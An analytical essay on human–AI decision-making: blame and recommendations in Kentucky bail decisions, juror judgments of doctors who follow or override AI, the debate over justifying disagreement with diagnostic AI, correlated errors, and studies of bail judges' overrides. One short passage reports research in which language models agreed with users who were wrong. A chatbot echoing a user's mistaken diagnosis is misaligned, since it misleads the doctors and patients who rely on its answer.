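If a recommendation distorts decisions, the tool's designer can make the tool give it less often. In the model, a tool whose users are afraid to override "detain" should generally recommend detention in fewer cases than would be best for users without that fear. But as "detain" becomes rarer, it signals a higher risk, so judges who receive it become even more cautious. McLaughlin and Spiess show in an example that society can still gain overall.

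The designer can also add a third output, such as "don't know", to a tool that would otherwise give only "detain" or "release". A judge who sees this output learns that the case is borderline and has no recommendation to defy.

Withholding can also help when the tool normally gives a full risk score, which is more surprising because the judge then loses information. One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples shows why it can help. The judge and the tool each have a signal between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the true risk is the average of the two. Either kind of error counts as a loss of 1, so the judge should release whenever the risk is 50% or less. Scores above 50% count as an implicit recommendation to detain.

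If errors made against that recommendation carry an extra loss of 2, the judge's threshold for detaining falls to 25%. When the tool's signal is 0.55, the lowest possible risk is 27.5%, so she detains every such defendant. She should have released the 45% for whom her own signal was 0.45 or lower.

Suppose the tool shows no score whenever its signal is between 0.45 and 0.55. The judge takes a missing score to mean a signal of about 0.5, fears no blame, and releases whenever her own signal is 0.5 or lower. When the tool's hidden signal is 0.55, she now errs only if her own signal is between 0.45 and 0.5, which is the case for 5% of defendants, all with a risk barely above 50%. When the hidden signal is 0.45, she makes a similarly small number of needless detentions, which she would have avoided with the score. Withholding the score is worthwhile in the middle of the range, where it adds little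 information, but would not be at a signal of 0.9.

Whether the remedy works depends on how people interpret a missing score. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge treats it as neutral. If she knew that the tool mostly withheld scores for dangerous defendants, a missing score would itself be a warning, and releasing the defendant anyway could carry the same risk of blame.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a risk score

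The model is difficult to test on real decisions because organisations usually introduce a prediction and a recommendation together. If behaviour then changes, people may be responding to what the prediction taught them or to having a recommendation they would have to defy. Kentucky introduced the two separately, which allowed Albright to study the effect of the recommendation.

From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky calculated a defendant's risk with a checklist of 12 questions, worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 was "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 or more "high". An officer then described the case to a judge by telephone, and could give the risk level but not the number of points. The judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

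From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk levels were calculated. Judges who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The judges could already hear the risk levels, so the law should have changed nothing if recommendations work only by informing people. If recommendations change the consequences of an error for the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common below 14 points and stayed the same above. Albright tested these predictions with about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. She excluded offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests, so that a change in who came before the judges would not distort the result.

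Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, from a starting rate of 31%. This increase of about half appeared almost as soon as the law took effect. Judges still demanded money or detention in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended leniency, so they were often willing to override the recommendation despite any burden that placed on them.

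For a closer comparison, Albright looked at defendants who scored 13 or 14, just below and just above the cut-off, and so posed nearly the same risk. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision. But some of this gap came from the different labels, "moderate" and "high", and some came from more defendants just above the cut-off having felony convictions. Both differences existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

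The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional before June 2011. To separate this change from the effect of the recommendation, Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level. She compared decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Defendants with a score of 14 received lenient decisions 16% of the time, so this is an increase of 30–40% in marginal cases.

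Some accounts of this research give a higher figure of 50% for marginal cases, which Albright (2024) reported in an earlier draft and McKay (2025) repeats in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed's magazine. Even the newer range is less certain than it looks, because it accounts for uncertainty about how much the labels contributed but not for sampling error, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

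The recommendation also affected decisions when the prediction could have added little to what judges already knew. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, with no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, so any judge could see that they were low-risk. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright concludes that the recommendation made errors less damaging for judges. As she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Her data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The recommendation came from a state law, so some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have wanted to avoid giving even a short reason for overriding it. The study shows that a recommendation can change decisions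 without adding much to what people know, but it doesn't measure fear of blame.

The effect on jailing may also have been small. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the Kentucky reform had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's findings, because Albright counted bail decisions rather than people in jail. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail may otherwise have paid it and gone home.

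### Relief for following, or a penalty for overriding

Kentucky's recommendation encouraged release, the riskier action, so it does not test the case of a judge who is afraid to release someone against a warning. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a "release" recommendation works by adding a penalty for needless detention. This fits Kentucky poorly, because nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. In Albright's own model, a judge who releases someone on the legislature's recommendation takes less of the blame if he commits a crime than she would have with no recommendation. Judges in New York have deflected blame in a similar way. According to a news report that Albright cites, they routinely stated in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

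Adding a penalty for one error can lead to the same decision as reducing the loss from the other. In the worked example, an extra loss of 1 for needless detention raised the threshold for release to 40%. Reducing the judge's loss from a bad release by 1.5 has the same effect, since 1 / (1 + 3 − 1.5) = 40%. Someone who saw only her decisions could not tell which change had been made.

An organisation that wants people to use their own judgment needs to know why they follow an AI. If staff fear punishment for overriding it, a promise to protect reasonable overrides may help. If they follow it because they are blamed less for errors they share with the AI, that promise will change little, and the organisation would have to hold them responsible for the errors they accepted. Relief from blame can also be useful. A judge who expects terrible publicity might behave as if a bad release cost 9 instead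 of 3, and so release only defendants whose risk is below 10%. If following the AI reduced that cost by 6, her cut-off would return to 25%. Kentucky's legislature apparently wanted this kind of shift. It set the cut-off at 14 points, although a cut-off of 4 would have matched how lenient judges already were.

### Do jurors blame doctors who override an AI?

In the model, decision-makers expect to be penalised for overriding the AI. Whether they are right depends on how others judge them afterwards. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a sample of US adults acting as potential jurors. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected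 the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, and not on juries. The average ratings were:

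| Participants | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts non-standard advice | Rejects non-standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

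When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups rated the doctor who accepted it as more reasonable than the doctor who rejected it. But rejecting the standard dose meant giving five times as much of the drug, so the lower ratings may partly reflect the unusual treatment. A fairer comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023. Among the German doctors, it raised the rating of the non-standard dose by 0.76 points, but its effect on the standard dose (0.24 points) was too small to distinguish from chance.

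Tacconelli and colleagues take their US results as a sign that the earlier finding is robust over time. The pattern held, but the effect shrank to about a third of its former size. The experiments can't show whether people have become less impressed by AI or the two samples differed in some other way.

When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, following it did not protect doctors. Participants in the three newer samples judged accepting and rejecting this advice about equally reasonable. A doctor who accepted it followed the AI but departed from standard care, while a doctor who rejected it followed standard care but went against the AI, and the two considerations roughly cancelled out. These results give little support to legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would deter doctors from taking unusual AI advice, and no support to the idea that "the AI recommended it" is a general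 defence.

Tobia and colleagues also point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of injury as well as the chance of being held liable after one. Suppose that following the AI would reduce a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit after an injury from 40% to 30%, but she believes the advice is wrong and would raise the chance of injury from 5% to 10%. Her overall risk of liability would then rise from 2% to 3%.

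None of these experiments included a doctor who had no AI, so their results don't show how much of the difference is a penalty for overriding and how much is relief for following. An experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, included that comparison. Its 1,334 US participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had found the abnormality, in others the AI had missed it too, and in others there was no AI. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants found against her, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software. Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that radiologists could be worse off missing something an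 AI had flagged than missing the same thing with no AI. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

In this setting, radiologists seem to face a penalty for overriding the software but get little protection from following it. If a radiologist thinks a marked spot is only a blood vessel, it is still safest for her to order the follow-up scan, just as the judge in the model detained a defendant she should have released. If the software marks nothing, she can't count on that to excuse a miss. Kentucky's judges may have been better placed because a legislature had publicly taken responsibility for the recommendation, though no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

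These judgments come from individuals who read a short text, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. Participants were also less severe towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned how often the AI was wrong, as AuntMinnie reports in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The way the radiologist works may matter too. Penn State describes a later study by the same team in *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In that study, which involved a missed brain bleed, participants considered the radiologist less liable if the radiologist had read the scan twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the second reading would help when the AI has also missed the bleed.

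## Should disagreeing with an AI require more justification than agreeing?

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason when they overrode the state's recommendation on bail, but not when they followed it. A duty to give reasons for a decision is called a *burden of justification*. Placing it only on overrides makes overriding harder, so such a rule needs a defence. The usual defence is that a decision to override rests on the person's judgment against the system's output, while a decision to follow is supported by both. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much weight the system's support should carry.

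### A second opinion without reasons

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether a diagnostic AI could give a second opinion in place of another doctor. They mean a system that produces its own complete diagnosis, not one that only supplies extra information.

They start with the case of two doctors. If the doctors disagree, the one in charge has to justify her final diagnosis. This follows from the *equal weight view* in philosophy, which says that two equally competent people who draw different conclusions from the same evidence should each become less confident. If the doctors agree, the one in charge has "no reason to assume they could be mistaken", and her diagnosis is justified even if it later proves wrong.

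Two doctors can also settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons. One thinks a spot on a scan looks harmless because its edge is smooth, and the other points out that it has grown since last year. Then one of them changes her mind, or they order another test.

Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI cannot take part in such an exchange because its output stays the same whatever reasons the doctor offers. Some methods list the features that most influenced an output, but the doctor has to interpret the list using her own assumptions, so the reasons she finds there are partly hers. If she adjusted the system's settings until the output looked sensible, the output would no longer be a check on her judgment. So she cannot argue with the output, even though she is not allowed to ignore it.

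Their solution is the *rule of disagreement*. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts the initial diagnosis of the doctor in charge, another doctor must give a second opinion. If the AI agrees, no further step is needed. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the doctor in charge should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

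One objection is that an AI's excellent record is itself a reason to adopt its output. Kempt and Nagel reply that accuracy can decide a disagreement in favour of one side but cannot resolve it, because resolving it takes reasons about this patient. Requiring such reasons protects accountability, but it may lead doctors to reject some correct diagnoses, since two doctors can understand each other's reasons and both be wrong. Kempt and Nagel also accept an output that agrees with the doctor as confirming evidence, without asking for the reasons behind it. It is hard to see why those reasons should matter so much more when the AI disagrees.

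The rule requires a second doctor's opinion whichever way the first is leaning, so it does not penalise overriding as such. But a doctor who sees the AI's output before settling on a diagnosis can avoid the second opinion by agreeing with the AI. The rule therefore works only if she records her own diagnosis before seeing the output.

### Must a doctor justify agreeing?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreeing with an AI requires as much justification as disagreeing with it. A doctor who asks for a second opinion already has to explain why she was unsure, why she chose this colleague and what she learned. Agreement also needs explaining, because two doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different rules of thumb, for different reasons or by luck. They learn how good each other's judgment is by comparing reasons, which they need to do even when they agree. Doctors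 can't make this comparison with an opaque AI, whether it agrees with them or not.

If so, the rule of disagreement would also have to require another doctor after every agreement. The AI would then make diagnosis slower, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject the rule. They suggest making systems easier to interpret and training doctors to notice when a system's accuracy declines or its data are poor. They also accept that opacity matters less in simpler tasks, such as judging skin cancer by eye, where the link between visible features and the disease is fairly well understood.

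Their point about requesting a second opinion doesn't apply to software that runs on every scan, since nobody chose to consult it. Agreement for different reasons is also often a strength, though they treat it as a weakness. If a radiologist judges a spot by its growth and the software judges it by its texture, a single misleading feature is less likely to fool both. Agreement is more worrying when both rely on the same misleading feature. A hospital could meet a duty to justify agreement with a figure for how often its doctors and its software are wrong together, instead of calling another doctor every time.

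Sometimes a clinician and an AI agree on a wrong decision, which is called a false confirmation. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) report in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) consider false confirmations a particular problem in medicine, because they strengthen the clinician's belief in the wrong decision and make her less likely to question the output. Under the rule of disagreement, no other doctor would look at such a case, because the clinician and the AI agree.

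### How much is a shared answer worth?

Suppose a physician is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases and an AI in 90%, and that their errors are independent, meaning the physician is no more likely to err on cases the AI gets wrong than on others. Both are right in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. They therefore agree in 78% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 0.765/0.78 = 98% of the time.

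Now suppose that both are wrong together in 8% of cases. Each is still as accurate as before, but a shared answer is right only 0.83/0.91 = 91% of the time:

| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Both wrong in 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 830 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 80 |
| Only the physician right | 85 | 20 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 70 |
| Agreed cases | 780 | 910 |
| Share of agreed cases that are right | 98% | 91% |

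In the second scenario, the physician's agreement barely raises the chance that the AI is right, which was already 90%. With these accuracies, the agreement rate equals 75% plus twice the share of cases in which both are wrong. If agreement rises from 78% to 91% and neither judge has become more accurate, they are wrong together more often, though a hospital might take the rise as a good sign.

The 8% is invented, but there are good reasons to expect correlated errors. Some scans are hard for everyone, and an AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses can reproduce their mistakes. Grote and Berens, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, think a clinician who disagrees with a diagnostic algorithm can reasonably defer to it because it was probably trained on the opinions of several expert clinicians. Such training also makes the algorithm's agreement with a clinician less informative.

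Correlated errors also weaken the rule of disagreement. Suppose the second doctor settles every disputed case and is right in 85% of them. Final accuracy is then 95.2% if the physician's and the AI's errors are independent, but only 90.7% in the 8% scenario. Always following the AI would give 90%. If the second doctor repeats half of the first doctor's mistakes in the disputed cases, accuracy in the 8% scenario falls to 88.2%. Even a perfect second doctor would not correct the 80 shared errors, because she sees only the disputed cases.

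Disputed cases still deserve more checking than agreed ones. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Someone who checked agreed cases would find an error in one of every 52 if errors were independent and in about one of every 11 in the 8% scenario. This difference is a reason to check disagreements more even before anyone knows who is right, though Pozzi and colleagues write that treating agreement and disagreement differently is unwarranted without that knowledge.

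Still, most of the errors in the 8% scenario are in the agreed cases. If the physician deferred to the AI in every dispute, 20 errors would remain among the 90 disputed cases and 80 among the 910 agreed ones. Checking all 910 would be expensive, as Jongsma and Sand fear, but a hospital could check a random sample. In 200 agreed cases, it should find about 4 errors if the physician's and the AI's errors are independent and about 18 in the 8% scenario, which is enough to tell the two apart. The check has to verify the diagnoses, for instance with biopsy results or a scan taken a year later, rather than seek confirmation of them.

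### Counting the same evidence twice

A physician who knew how much her errors overlapped with the AI's could allow for the overlap. But people may show *correlation neglect*, treating overlapping evidence as independent and so counting the shared part twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects people who use AI.

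In the model, evidence consists of separate cues, each with a score for how strongly it supports one answer over the other. (The scores are log-likelihood ratios, which can be added when cues are independent.) For example, a radiologist gives a spot's irregular edge 3 points towards cancer, but gives 4 points against cancer because the spot has not grown since an old scan. Her total is 1 point against cancer. The software uses only the edge, so its score is 3 points towards cancer. She has already counted the edge, so she should keep her answer. If she adds the software's 3 points to her total, she counts the edge twice, gets 2 points towards cancer and changes her answer without any new evidence.

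When the radiologist and the software agree, counting their shared evidence twice can't change her answer, because both scores point the same way, but it can make her overconfident. Suppose that each of them, on their own evidence, puts the odds that a spot is harmless at 4 to 1, or 80%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If it is identical, the odds are still 4 to 1. If they share half of their cues, the probability in the model is about 86%. A radiologist who thinks the probability is 94% may skip a test that she would have ordered at 80%.

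So in this model, people lose accuracy to correlation neglect only when the AI disagrees with them and pulls them away from better-founded answers. If they already have more than half of the AI's cues and give its answer full weight, a weak AI can make them less accurate than they would be alone. At 90% overlap, a physician who is right 85% of the time would do better alone than with an AI that is right less than about 82% of the time. Distrust offers some protection, because people who give the AI too little weight also give less weight to the repeated evidence.

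Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers stated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the 2,199 pairs of answers the team analysed, accuracy was 61.2% without the AI and 82.4% with it.

These data rule out complete correlation neglect, in which people ignore all the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, but they don't establish how much of the overlap, if any, people ignore. The team had assumed complete neglect in an earlier model, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The overlap was also small, as the workers already had about 7% of the evidence behind GPT-4o's answers and 13% of the evidence behind those of a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b.

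The workers' clearest mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. When GPT-4o contradicted them, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A rule built the same way for Llama did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, comparing an AI that repeats a user's view to an echo chamber. The comparison fairly describes the team's model, but not what the team found in the data.

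Kong and colleagues cite better evidence of correlation neglect, from experiments on how people form beliefs in general. The evidence for AI is less direct. Park and colleagues cite *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of AI systems' step-by-step explanations, for the finding that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely. This would make a shared error harder to catch, but it doesn't show that people misjudge how independent the AI is.

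Park and colleagues also cite research in which language models agreed with users who were wrong. If a doctor types her diagnosis into a chatbot and asks whether it is right, the chatbot may agree even if it would have given a different, correct diagnosis had she not mentioned hers. Its agreement would then be no evidence that her diagnosis is right.

### When doctor and AI propose different treatments

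Critics also object to how the rule of disagreement handles disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient who arrives at hospital short of breath, with a history of intestinal bleeding and kidney disease. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An AI, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinner. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no blood thinner and monitor the patient closely. Clots in the lung can kill, but small ones may not need treatment, and the drug can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open.

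Dr Parker could defer to the AI. Pozzi and colleagues report that Bjerring and Busch believe a doctor should agree with an AI whose judgments are better than hers, though her practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from doing so. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is. They also point out that Dr Parker has information the AI lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard that the patient fears bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners. The second objection is stronger because it would still apply if the AI were far more accurate.

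She could overrule the AI. Guidelines often require that doctors be able to do this but rarely explain when it is appropriate. Overruling can discard useful information and can be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues mention the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where five people suffered serious injuries in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

Or she could ask a second doctor, as Kempt and Nagel propose. But a patient with a clot may need treatment quickly. And although a third opinion always produces a majority on a yes-or-no question, there are several possible treatments here, so the second doctor might recommend yet another one.

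Pozzi and colleagues propose that Dr Parker first work out why she and the AI differ. The two may have different evidence, if the AI used only the scan while she also examined the patient. Or they may have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently. The AI's plan guards against the clot and hers against bleeding, so neither is necessarily a mistake, and the patient's priorities also matter. Depending on the source of the disagreement, she could repeat a test, consult a specialist or choose a short course of blood thinner that lies between the two plans. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for all disagreements, and they think some do not need resolving because they reveal real uncertainty.

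This approach suits a choice among several treatments better than a scan that a radiologist must call normal or suspicious. It also depends on knowing what the AI took into account, which, as Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge, becomes harder as a system uses more kinds of data. A hospital can at least tell its doctors which data the system received. The middle option, a short course, still carries some risk of bleeding and may be too little if the AI was right. A doctor who fears blame and has no protocol to protect her may follow the AI whatever the source of the disagreement.

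### Which premises survive?

Kempt and Nagel are right that disagreement calls for reasons. When a doctor and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, whether or not the AI counts as the doctor's peer. But this gives the doctor as much reason to justify adopting the AI's diagnosis as keeping her own. Requiring reasons only from people who override the AI needs a different defence, such as evidence that the AI is usually right when the two disagree. The ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o might have benefited from such a requirement, because they overrode the model too often.

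The claim that agreement needs no justification holds only if someone has shown that the doctor and the AI rarely make the same mistakes. The hospital is better placed to check this than a doctor deciding a single case, because it takes many cases to measure how often that happens.

The claim that an AI cannot answer with reasons is less plausible now than in 2021, because a doctor can challenge a chatbot's answer and it will either give reasons for the answer or change it. But if a chatbot changes its answer even when the doctor is wrong, the change doesn't show that the doctor was right. When a system is opaque, its agreement with a doctor is as hard to explain as its disagreement, so opacity cannot justify requiring doctors to give reasons only when they disagree.

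## When people override an AI, are they usually right?

Demanding reasons only from people who override an AI makes sense if their overrides are usually wrong, and many probably are. The physician who is right in 85% of cases, working with an AI that is right in 90%, is right in only 39% of their disagreements if their errors are independent, and in 22% if both are wrong in 8% of cases. So if she overrode the AI every time they disagreed, she would usually be wrong, even though she is nearly as accurate as it is. She can do better by overriding it only when she knows something it doesn't.

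Early research mostly studied whether people are willing to use algorithms at all, rather than whether they are right when they override them.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave algorithm aversion its name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

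Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency and called it *algorithm appreciation* in a 2019 paper of that name. Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a number as advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the same number when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

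Differences in what the participants knew and what they were comparing explain much of the conflict. The people who avoided the model had seen it fail, whereas Logg and her colleagues mostly gave their participants no feedback. Those participants also preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's, but less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

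Professionals often have their own opinion and remember the tool's last mistake, so these experiments suggest that they will override it too often. But the experiments used artificial tasks in which participants had little information that the algorithm lacked. A professional at work could override the tool because she has such information, and judging whether she was right requires knowing how the case turned out.

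### Scoring overrides when some outcomes are missing

Judges often override software recommendations when setting bail. Albright's study of Kentucky examined what leads judges to follow a recommendation, but not whether they were right when they didn't. Angelova and colleagues studied whether overrides were right, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. The two kinds of override were about equally common because the software recommended release much more often.

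A judge may override the tool only because she is more lenient than the people who designed it, even if she agrees with it about who is dangerous. To separate leniency from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of those defendants with that of the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency would release the same people as it would at that rate, so the misconduct rates can differ only if she ranks defendants differently.

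The harder problem is that judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved. But the court's rota made it practically random which judge a defendant faced within a given shift, so all the judges saw similar people. If one judge released nearly all defendants with scores below some cut-off, their behaviour shows how the whole group would behave, including the people a stricter judge would have jailed. Where no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, and extended the trend line to 100%.

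The software recommended releasing a little over 80% of defendants, and the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for that group. A judge who releases about the same share, with a misconduct rate of 17%, has therefore done about three percentage points worse than the algorithm would have.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their departures from its ranking raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points and hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. When compared with a more sophisticated algorithm, 95% of judges did worse. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants by lottery, but this figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about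 40% to nearly all of them.

A simple count of outcomes makes the judges' overrides look better than they were. The published shares imply that roughly 29% of the people they released against a "detain" recommendation missed court or faced a new arrest, so about seven in ten of these overrides ended well. But most defendants stay out of trouble, no matter who decides which ones to release. The judges were also jailing 12% of a group with a misconduct rate of only about 14%. They could have reduced misconduct while jailing the same number of people by detaining some of the riskier defendants they released and releasing some of those they jailed.

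Judging whether overrides are usually right therefore means comparing them with what the algorithm would have done with the same freedom to release people, because an override can turn out well and still be the worse choice.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations often ended up with worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients benefit from treatment. But some evidence points the other way: Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

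### What did the better judges do differently?

About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise). To find out what distinguished these judges, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 into a likely stronger and a likely weaker group. They put a judge in the stronger group if there was more than a 10% chance that she at least matched the algorithm. The division is rough, because that threshold is low and the data on each judge are noisy. Even so, the stronger group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm would have had, and the weaker group had 3.5 points more.

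The stronger judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates to the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

The remaining explanation was information that the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs, then estimated what would have happened if the judges had always decided as predicted. The two groups would have had almost identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The stronger judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, so the other information they considered helped them. The weaker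 judges' actual decisions were worse than their predicted ones, so they would have done better to apply their usual habits to the algorithm's inputs and ignore everything else they knew about the defendant.

Judges in this court generally decided before the hearing, using a report that often contained this extra information. It listed things the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Compared with the stronger judges, the weaker ones were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

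The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate barely changed.

Information that the system lacks can help people override it correctly, but only if they know which of it matters. That is hard to learn in a bail court, where needless detentions stay hidden but the rare violent crime by someone on release is highly visible. From years of such feedback, people might learn to fear bad publicity but not to recognise who is dangerous, which would explain why experience made no difference. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, by contrast, immediate feedback and a payment for accuracy together doubled the rate at which people overrode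 wrong advice.

Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), a companion study of bail judges, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Judges would act this way if they faced serious consequences for departing from a recommendation.

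Judges who override badly did not get clearly better results by overriding less. This is consistent with the 90% figure, which comes from a comparison that keeps the number of people in jail the same and changes only who is jailed. Before an election, judges seem instead to have jailed more people, most of whom would probably have stayed out of trouble anyway.

### Call workers who noticed that the score was wrong

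The best-known case in favour of overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The county gave its workers a tool that uses administrative records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. After the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

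De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. They found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something about the cases.

They were well placed to spot the tool's wrong scores. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool had not used, and they could check the score against the family's records, which the fault in the tool's calculation had not altered. If the tool gave a low score to a family with a long and worrying history, they could see the mismatch.

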